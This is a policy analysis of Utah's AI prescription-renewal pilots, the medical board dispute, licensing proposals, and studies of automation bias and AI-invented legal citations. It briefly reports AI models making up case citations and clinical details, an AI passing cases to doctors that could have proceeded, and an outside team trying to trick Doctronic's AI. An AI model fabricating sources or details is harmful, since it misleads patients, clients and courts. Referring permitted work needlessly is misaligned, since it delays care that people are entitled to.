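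Under the agreement, doctors first approve every renewal. In the middle phase, they review every renewal for 1,000 patients, but only after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they check only a sample. The signed version ended the first phase after 250 patients in total. The office has since required 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and it must still approve the move to the middle phase. Counting each group separately is a clear improvement, because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets are very weak evidence that blood thinners will be renewed safely.

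Even so, 250 cases is a small sample for detecting rare dangers. If the AI missed something dangerous in one of every 500 patients, there would be about a 60% chance that 250 patients included no such case, and an 8% chance that 1,250 patients included none. The later reviews therefore matter as much as the first phase.

Every prescription in Utah's AI pilots carries the name and licence of a human doctor. The company must also insure itself or buy malpractice insurance that covers the AI's mistakes. Doctronic says it has the first policy of this kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Yet the office found that Doctronic's terms of service included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May, when the service had been running for about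 four months, the office proposed removing the statement and lifting the cap for renewals.

### Legion Health, Nolla and the other pilots

Utah's agreement with Legion Health is narrower. It lets the AI renew only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, and not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The Utah Department of Commerce, which houses the AI office, estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. The AI must pass a patient to a human at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. But TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases need only reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. With eight-hour business days, that could mean three business days, which is far too long for someone in danger.

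ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added three more pilots in October 2026. August AI handles refills. Expect Fitness assesses people with pelvic floor problems and gives them exercises. Nolla Health's AI may diagnose acne and write the first prescription, whereas the other prescribing pilots extend a decision that a doctor has already made.

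*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla charges from $4.99 a month. Its AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin, and no tablets. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Acne is a sensible place to begin, since the patient can see whether the treatment works and a wrong choice of cream rarely does lasting damage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that, as a general rule, it is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

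The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the terms for Nolla. The agreement's twelve months start when the service opens to customers, and the company's user terms may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The state seems to have learned from Doctronic's agreement in setting these terms. A serious injury would have to be reported to the state within 24 hours, and doctors would go back to reviewing every case.

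The pilots differ in how much agreement between the AI and its reviewers they demand:

| Pilot | AI's task | Doctors approve before the pharmacy | Agreement needed | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | No figure in the signed agreement | Every renewal for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% | The next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample |
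| Nolla | Diagnose acne and prescribe for the skin | Every case, by two doctors, across hundreds of cases | At least 95%, with no missed exclusion | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month |

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a passing score. The later agreements are stricter on this point. Legion's AI could differ from its reviewers in at most four of the first 250 cases.

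### What the pilots have found

The state has published results only for Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two agreed with the AI 97% of the time, according to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

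The AI therefore recommended about two renewals per 100 requests that neither doctor would have approved without knowing more. Once doctors review only a sample, most of those renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. They would not necessarily hurt anyone, as the office has described the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild and received no report of a serious incident in the first three months. The AI was also quite cautious, and doctors thought that 31% of the cases it passed to them could have gone ahead. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the office welcomed this and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

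The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, presents the results as reviewers agreeing with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but the 97% figure favors the AI because a second doctor checked only the recommendations that the first doubted. Nobody rechecked renewals that the first doctor had approved too easily. Doctronic would have missed both Legion's and Nolla's pass marks if only the first doctor's verdict had counted, although the pilots may count agreement differently.

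The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could overlook a question the AI should have asked but didn't, as the doctor did in the knee case. The state has ordered an independent review. An outside team that tried to trick the AI found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

Before launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic still cites the 99.2% figure to people seeking refills on its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* page. But the study provides little evidence about renewals, because treating a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three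 months.

Doctronic's twelve months ran out in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, though according to the office's FAQ, state law allows two. Extension isn't automatic, and the FAQ doesn't mention Doctronic receiving one. Without an extension, the usual rules apply again and the AI may not authorise renewals. Doctronic could probably continue much as in the first phase, with the AI collecting the history and a doctor approving each renewal. The pilot was still in that phase about seven months after launch, so the unreviewed renewals that worry its critics had not begun by then.

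### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office asking it to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, dates the letter to March, when the AI office's director, Zach Boyd, discussed the pilot at a board meeting.

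The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. It promised to involve the board more in future but didn't claim to have consulted it beforehand. It also noted that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the AP that members had in effect been told they had no say.

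On safety, the board argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on an outdated treatment for years. The state replied that the AI must ask the questions a doctor would ask, that it passes difficult cases to a doctor, and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. This addresses the concern about outdated treatment fairly well. It is less convincing on clinical judgement, because the pilot is supposed to find out whether an AI's questions can replace a doctor's assessment.

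The board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients. The state denied having any interest in a company's profits, and the board offered no evidence of one. Doctronic has a financial interest, as does every private clinic.

The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the service in April, but it didn't address the board's larger objection to what would happen once doctors no longer reviewed every renewal. The state also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

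The board's pressure seems to have had other effects. Two weeks later, the office proposed in its memorandum new safeguards for drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had criticised. Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, have since come off Doctronic's list. The office and the board have formed a joint working group, and the Utah Department of Commerce has announced that outside evaluators will help oversee the pilots.

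### Criticism from outside Utah

Public Citizen wrote to the office in May to support the suspension. It asked for records showing when doctors overrule the AI, since a name on a prescription doesn't prove that anyone looked at the case. It also wanted companies to keep enough data for investigators, tell patients how closely a doctor was involved, and stop using terms such as "AI doctor". Utah could adopt all of these measures without ending the pilots, but Public Citizen also wanted a clinician to review each patient's circumstances, which would rule out the later phases.

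Public Citizen's letter draws on two articles from 2026. According to Public Citizen, Sara Gerke and colleagues argue in *Utah's Prescription-Renewal Pilot Program* (*New England Journal of Medicine*) that licensed professionals are better suited than software to monitoring treatment, adjusting doses and reassessing patients. Michelle Mello warns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*) that AI companies can protect themselves by contract while patients struggle to get the records needed to find out what happened. Public Citizen cites both articles for the argument that a prescribing AI is probably a medical device, which would put it under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation.

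Mello's criticism is more measured than the letter might suggest. According to TechRepublic's summary of her article, she credits Utah with meaningful safeguards but finds too little pre-launch evidence and no settled answer on accountability. The state lists her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, took a similar position in June. It opposes renewals without a doctor's review until independent research shows that they are safe. It does not consider the AI's agreement with doctors sufficient evidence, and wants studies of whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly refuses refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. Supporters of Utah's approach should find this position the easiest to accept, since it describes evidence that could change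 the College's mind. But collecting that evidence requires using the AI on real patients, and a trial in which doctors still approve every case cannot fully show what happens when they don't.

### Licensing AI systems

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the AP that Utah has in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He doesn't oppose that, but wants an AI to meet standards as demanding as those for doctors. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to formally license AI medical services.

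Utah's slides for the board sketch one way this could work. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue to police it afterwards. The slides' three other ideas are having the AI work under a doctor's supervision, requiring evidence from structured clinical trials, and monitoring each AI for as long as it is in use. The state also asked the board to help it evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

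The comparison with a young doctor works well for the residency but less well for the licence. Doctronic's phases already resemble a residency, with a supervisor who checks everything at first and less later. But a doctor's licence covers nearly all of medicine, because examiners assume that someone who has trained for years will recognise the limits of her knowledge. An AI's licence would have to list the tasks it covers and apply to a particular version, since an update can change how the AI behaves for all its patients at once. The state would also need a company or a person to hold the licence and bear its loss, because the threat of suspension doesn't deter a model as it does a doctor.

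Federal law is another obstacle, because it generally requires a prescription drug to be prescribed by a practitioner licensed to prescribe it, and Utah cannot waive that. Putting a doctor's name on every renewal may satisfy the rule, although no court seems to have tested this for an AI. States license medical professionals, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, and its executives would not tell the AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

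David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. It would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill creates no tests of its own, doesn't require a doctor to supervise, and leaves open who is liable for mistakes. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and faces the same January deadline as the RISE Act.

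### Laws that reserve advice to humans

Illinois has taken the opposite approach to therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may not let an AI engage in any form of therapeutic communication with clients, make therapeutic decisions independently, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. An AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

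The law still lets a therapist use AI for appointments, bills and reminders, and for keeping records and notes. If the AI works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must first agree in writing. The law also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. In a mixed chat, an AI could therefore book the session and write it up afterwards, but it could not ask a client how her week had been and respond as a therapist would.

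The Illinois law is clear about services that call themselves therapy, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot that someone confides in. Some therapy apps blocked users in Illinois after the law passed, and those users may turn instead to chatbots that nobody designed to handle a crisis.

A bill in New York, S7263, would cover far more professions, including medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and law. It would make the company that runs a chatbot liable if the chatbot gives a "substantive response, information, or advice" that it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. A user could sue for her losses, and for her lawyer's fees if the violation was wilful. The company could not avoid liability by telling her she was talking to a machine. A Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026. It will lapse unless both houses pass it by the end of 2026, when the legislative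 session ends.

The bill is narrower than that quotation suggests. A person can legally say that ibuprofen is a painkiller, so a chatbot could too. But since the line between information and advice is often unclear, a company facing lawsuits from users would probably block many harmless answers. The bill also makes no exception for an AI that has passed tests, so it would prohibit advice even from a chatbot that always answers correctly.

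### People who would get no advice at all

Critics of these laws object that many people who can't get advice from an AI will get none at all. A patient whose prescription runs out on a Friday may have no doctor to call, and an appointment with a new doctor in Utah can take weeks or months. The shortage is worse in law. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

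This dispute has already arisen in New York over human advisers. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help people answer debt collection lawsuits, using a one-page form that the state provides. Many people sued over debts never respond and lose automatically. A federal judge issued an order protecting the programme in 2022, but an appeals court set it aside in 2025 and sent the case back. If New York can stop trained volunteers from explaining a one-page form, it is unlikely to be more permissive with a chatbot.

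People who want to reserve advice for licensed humans accept that there is a shortage but would fill it with more humans. States can let nurses and pharmacists do more, as Utah has done with prescribing. Pharmacists there can already supply up to 30 days of many drugs in an emergency. An AI can also do most of the preparation and leave the decision to a professional, who could then see more people. Public Citizen argues that pressure for efficiency cannot justify weaker safeguards. Some also fear a two-tier system in which wealthier people see doctors and everyone else gets software.

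The pharmacist's emergency refill is a good solution for the Friday patient, but it only postpones the problem. The concern about a two-tier system is also fair, but people without a doctor are already in the lower tier, and banning the AI would leave them there. More nurses and pharmacists would help them most, but training takes years, and neither Illinois's law nor New York's bill funds it. Until then, the case for letting the AI advise alone is strongest where doing nothing is dangerous and the task is narrow, such as renewing a blood pressure prescription that is about to run out. It is much weaker where waiting would do little harm or where the AI would have to recognise a danger the patient hasn't mentioned.

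### The knee case under both views

No Utah agreement would allow the AI in the knee case to recommend ibuprofen by itself, since none of the pilots covers joint pain. Supporters of approved AI would want it to pass tests first, including tests on patients who take blood thinners, and would add a fixed rule that sends every such patient to a doctor. That rule would have protected the woman better than a forty-second approval did, provided the AI asked about her medicines or could read her record. A test based only on agreement with doctors might have missed the fault, because the doctor approved the draft and the case would have counted as a success. A licensed doctor gave the final approval, as people who want only licensed humans to advise would require, and the patient still ended up in hospital. Those people would also have to insist, as Public Citizen does, that the doctor really consider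 the patient's circumstances, which here meant opening her record.

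## Whether a professional's review catches the AI's mistakes

If professionals reliably catch the AI's mistakes, holding them responsible for everything in the chat protects patients, and there is a strong case for requiring a licensed human to approve all individualised advice. If they don't, holding them responsible gives an injured patient someone to sue but makes patients hardly any safer. It then makes more sense to hold the clinic or the developer responsible, since they decide how review works. The case for letting a well-tested AI advise alone also becomes stronger, because a doctor's approval adds less than it seems to.

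Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine how review could fail even with a good AI. A clinic buys a system that outperforms its doctors, reduces the doctors to "controllers" who check its output, and gives each of them more patients because checking is quick. The doctors soon have so little time that most accept what the AI suggests. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how well doctors catch an AI's mistakes in simulations and with real patients.

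### Google's study of g-AMIE

Google's g-AMIE takes patients' histories and leaves individualised advice to a doctor. It consists of three AI agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have far surpassed. The first agent interviews the patient in much the same steps as AMIE in Boston, but doesn't present any diagnoses. The second screens every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individualised advice, trying up to three times. The third drafts a message to the patient and writes a structured note for the doctor, covering what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. The doctor sees the note and the draft message next to the full transcript and can edit both before releasing the message.

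*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes Google's test of the arrangement on 60 simulated cases. Actors played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor with only a few years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing whether a human or an AI had produced them. Another 19 doctors rated the work before and after the reviewers' edits.

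g-AMIE withheld individualised advice in 90% of cases. The nurses and physician assistants did so in 92%, and the doctors in 72%. Raters found no case in which g-AMIE had definitely given advice, and its lapses were mostly borderline, such as asking a patient to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. It also asked about 64% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each case, against 40% and 52% for the two human groups. Even a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them.

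A high acceptance rate is poor evidence that either the AI's drafts or the professional's reviews were good. The reviewing doctors accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, but they saw a clinically significant reason to edit the message in 45% of cases. The independent raters also thought that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

The reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of cases (13 cases) and better in only 6.7% (4 cases). When the same doctors edited the human groups' notes, they improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of cases. Regression towards the mean may explain part of the difference, since g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with and an edit had more room to lower their rating than to raise it. But edits will have the same limited room to improve diagnoses at a clinic that buys an accurate AI.

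Doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or misreported, which they could check against the transcript, and they improved its plans for follow-up. They were less successful when they replaced its diagnosis or choice of tests with their own.

Review took doctors about 40% less time than full text consultations had in an earlier Google study, though a comparison between separate studies is rough. If that saving held in practice, a doctor could handle about two thirds more patients in the same hours.

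Google Research warns against concluding that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. The human groups had no training in this way of working, and doctors in particular learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and are used to telling patients what they think. The reviewers had no special training either, couldn't send the patient a quick question, and didn't know which tests the imaginary clinic could perform. They might well do better in their own clinics. But they had a median of 12 years' experience and had all supervised other clinicians, so reviewing an AI seems to be a skill that doctors don't automatically pick up by practising medicine.

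### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues tested review more directly in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about Covid vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

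The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and that only five of the 20 noticed the child's emergency. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

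The study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote replies without the AI, so it can't show how many would have missed the emergency by themselves, though some probably would have. But a doctor writing from scratch has to think of a cause for the child's symptoms. She can skip that step if she is given a sensible draft to approve, which is also why the ibuprofen draft was dangerous.

In real use, doctors seem to have been more sceptical. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed edits. Shryock's *AI can sound like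 a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations found that drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate details.

These figures are somewhat reassuring, because a doctor who ignores a draft cannot be misled by it. However, the New York drafts date from 2023 and 2024, and doctors had good reasons to ignore many of them. As the AI improves, doctors will reasonably use more drafts. Biro and colleagues point out that complacency grows with reliability. A doctor who has just approved fifty good drafts expects, usually correctly, that the next one will be good too.

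### Trials of automation bias

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that measured automation bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

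Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received altered advice. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since the altered advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. Neither the course nor the more than 12 minutes allowed per case prevented this loss.

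Experience seems to help professionals catch an AI's mistakes, but even very experienced ones miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. No clinic would keep an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, but rarer mistakes might be even harder to notice.

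Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions on their own. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether any source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

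The harm came mainly when a wrong answer seemed well supported. When the doctor was right, the AI was wrong, and no citation seemed to support the AI, the doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation did seem to support the AI, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and a doctor who was already inclined to agree with the AI may have been quicker to see support in a source. Even so, a reviewer clearly can't rely on a list of references without reading them.

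The Chinese trial of the intake chatbot PreA, by contrast, offers some evidence that specialists were not simply copying the AI. Tao and colleagues found that a computer model did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of specialists who had read PreA's report from the notes of those who hadn't. They consider this strong evidence, and their conclusion may be right, but the result also fits specialists who hardly used the report, which they had spent only about 15 seconds on. Since nobody planted mistakes, the trial can't show what a specialist would have done with a bad suggestion.

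*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks. These trials could overstate how often doctors miss the AI's mistakes when they see patients in person, because a patient in the room can say or show something that contradicts the AI. But a doctor who reviews a chat has only text to go on, so written cases match her work quite closely.

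### Whether doctors improve on the AI's advice

Even a doctor who catches some mistakes may not make the advice better overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three relevant randomised trials. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In their 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Both arrangements worked better than conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

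*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied real patients at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic that works much like a mixed chat. An AI asks the patient about 25 questions in five minutes, reads her medical record, and suggests a diagnosis, tests and treatment. A doctor then talks to her by video and makes the decision. Experienced doctors rated the AI's recommendations and the treating doctors' decisions for 461 visits in the summer of 2024, mostly for coughs, sore throats and urinary symptoms. They rated every visit in which the two differed and a sample of those in which they agreed.

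The AI and the doctor agreed in 57% of visits. The raters scored the AI higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor higher in 11.3%, and scored them equally in the rest. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' decisions. The AI followed guidelines more closely and recommended tests that doctors had skipped. Doctors were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department and adapting when a patient told them something different from what she had typed.

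The study has serious limits as a test of review. The doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how many did. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, which developed the AI, paid for the study, and its employees were among the raters. The study covered only complaints on which the AI had done well before, and it excluded 133 visits in which the AI was too uncertain to make a recommendation.

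Several of the doctors' advantages came from seeing patients and talking to them again, which hints at what doctors can add. A doctor who only approves drafts loses those advantages but still has to second-guess an AI that may know the guidelines better than she does.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies to patients and 10% of them are wrong. Reviewers fix 60% of the wrong drafts but spoil 2% of the good ones. That leaves 40 of the 100 wrong drafts uncorrected and adds 18 errors among the 900 good ones. Review is worthwhile here because 58 patients get a wrong reply instead of 100.

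If a better AI got only 2% of its drafts wrong, the same reviewers would fix 12 of the 20 wrong drafts and leave eight, but they would also spoil about 20 of the 980 good ones. About 28 patients would get a wrong reply, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

In general, let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that reviewers fix, and *h* the share of good drafts that they spoil. The share of wrong replies after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*. This is lower than *e* only if

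*e* > *h* / (*c* + *h*).

With *c* at 60% and *h* at 2%, the break-even point is about 3.2%. If reviewers caught only a third of mistakes, as in Biro and colleagues' study, it would be about 5.7%.

The results from Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study and Zeltzer and colleagues' study of a virtual clinic can be put into the same form. In the dermatology study, the reported counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 answers, and the doctors ended up right in 31 of those. The AI was right in the other 644, and the doctors ended up wrong in 67 of those. For the virtual clinic, the table counts a recommendation as wrong if the raters called it inadequate or potentially harmful.

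| | AI wrong (*e*) | Doctor right when AI wrong (*c*) | Doctor wrong when AI right (*h*) | Break-even point | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 60% | 2% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 24% | 17.4% |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | 14% | 61% | 18% | 23% | 21% |

In both studies the AI's error rate was below the break-even point, so patients would have received fewer wrong answers from the AI alone. But neither study asked doctors to approve a finished draft. The dermatologists answered first and often kept their own wrong answer, and some doctors at the virtual clinic may never have seen the AI's advice. A doctor who starts from a draft would probably introduce fewer errors but also correct fewer of the AI's mistakes.

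The formula counts all errors as equally serious, but some do more harm than others. A doctor who stops one fatal bleed has done more good than harm, even if she has replaced ten good recommendations with slightly worse ones. If the average mistake that reviewers fix is ten times as harmful as the average mistake they add, the break-even point in the invented example drops from 3.2% to about 0.3%. Review is therefore easiest to justify where a mistake could do the most harm, such as in advice about which drugs to combine.

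When mistakes become rarer, reviewers may also pay less attention and catch a smaller share of them. This would raise the break-even point just as the AI's error rate falls towards it. A clinic can lower the break-even point by reducing *h*. For example, it could ask doctors to check facts, open the record and write back to the patient when something is missing, but to change the AI's diagnosis only if they can give a specific reason. The g-AMIE results suggest that this would keep the most useful edits and avoid many of the harmful ones.

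### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers have a much easier check to make when an AI cites a court decision. They can look up the decision in a minute or two, and doing so almost never turns a good citation into a bad one. Because *h* is close to zero, this review reduces errors however accurate the AI is, but many lawyers skip it.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It had about 712 cases in late December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that some 90% of them were from that year. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The database grew by about five cases a day between those dates.

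The database shows that failures to check are common enough to burden the courts, but its total can't measure how often lawyers check. Charlotin generally includes a case in *AI Hallucination Cases* only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so mistakes that nobody noticed are missing. But the list also includes people who represented themselves, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

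Judges have had little patience with the excuse that an AI made the mistake. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Judge Linda Kevins of New York said such errors waste the other side's money and the court's time, and could damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on invented opinions. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. The lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose brief in a murder appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

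The local lawyer in one Delaware case was in a position like that of a hurried doctor. He said he had received a brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for it. The brief cited invented authorities, and a federal magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct by filing it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two but not on him. The lack of time may have spared him a penalty, but it did not excuse him from checking the brief.

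Policies and training have not stopped lawyers from filing briefs with AI errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief containing quotations that didn't exist. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. The court spared the firm because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that such filings have continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses on the proper use of AI.

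The output of specialised software also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools which look up real sources still gave invented or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools are probably better. The library also describes a 2026 change to court rules that requires verification in a filing that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule won't force anyone to check, but it makes it harder to claim afterwards that checking was someone else's job.

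The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in a court filing, and the judge may look too. Advice in a chat lacks this safeguard. If a law firm's chatbot gives a client the wrong deadline for suing and her lawyer approves the message, no opponent is there to point out the mistake, and she may learn of it only after the real deadline has passed.

### Changes to review that researchers have tested

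The most promising result comes from a trial that combined warnings with a check by other AIs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. The score averaged ratings from three language models of different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

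That is a worthwhile gain, roughly half the points doctors lost because of the faulty advice in the 2025 trial in Pakistan, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the doctors saw both kinds of warning together, we can't tell which of them helped. A traffic light may also create a new problem if doctors stop reading drafts marked green. In the knee case, the extra AIs could have found the blood thinner only with access to the record.

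Explaining the AI's reasoning has not reliably helped clinicians catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians became less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues, also cited there, found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. DHInsights reports that in a *Nature Medicine* study of skin lesions, laypeople in particular were easily swayed by an AI that sounded confident. A patient who reads the AI's reasoning in a mixed chat may therefore be even easier to mislead than her doctor.

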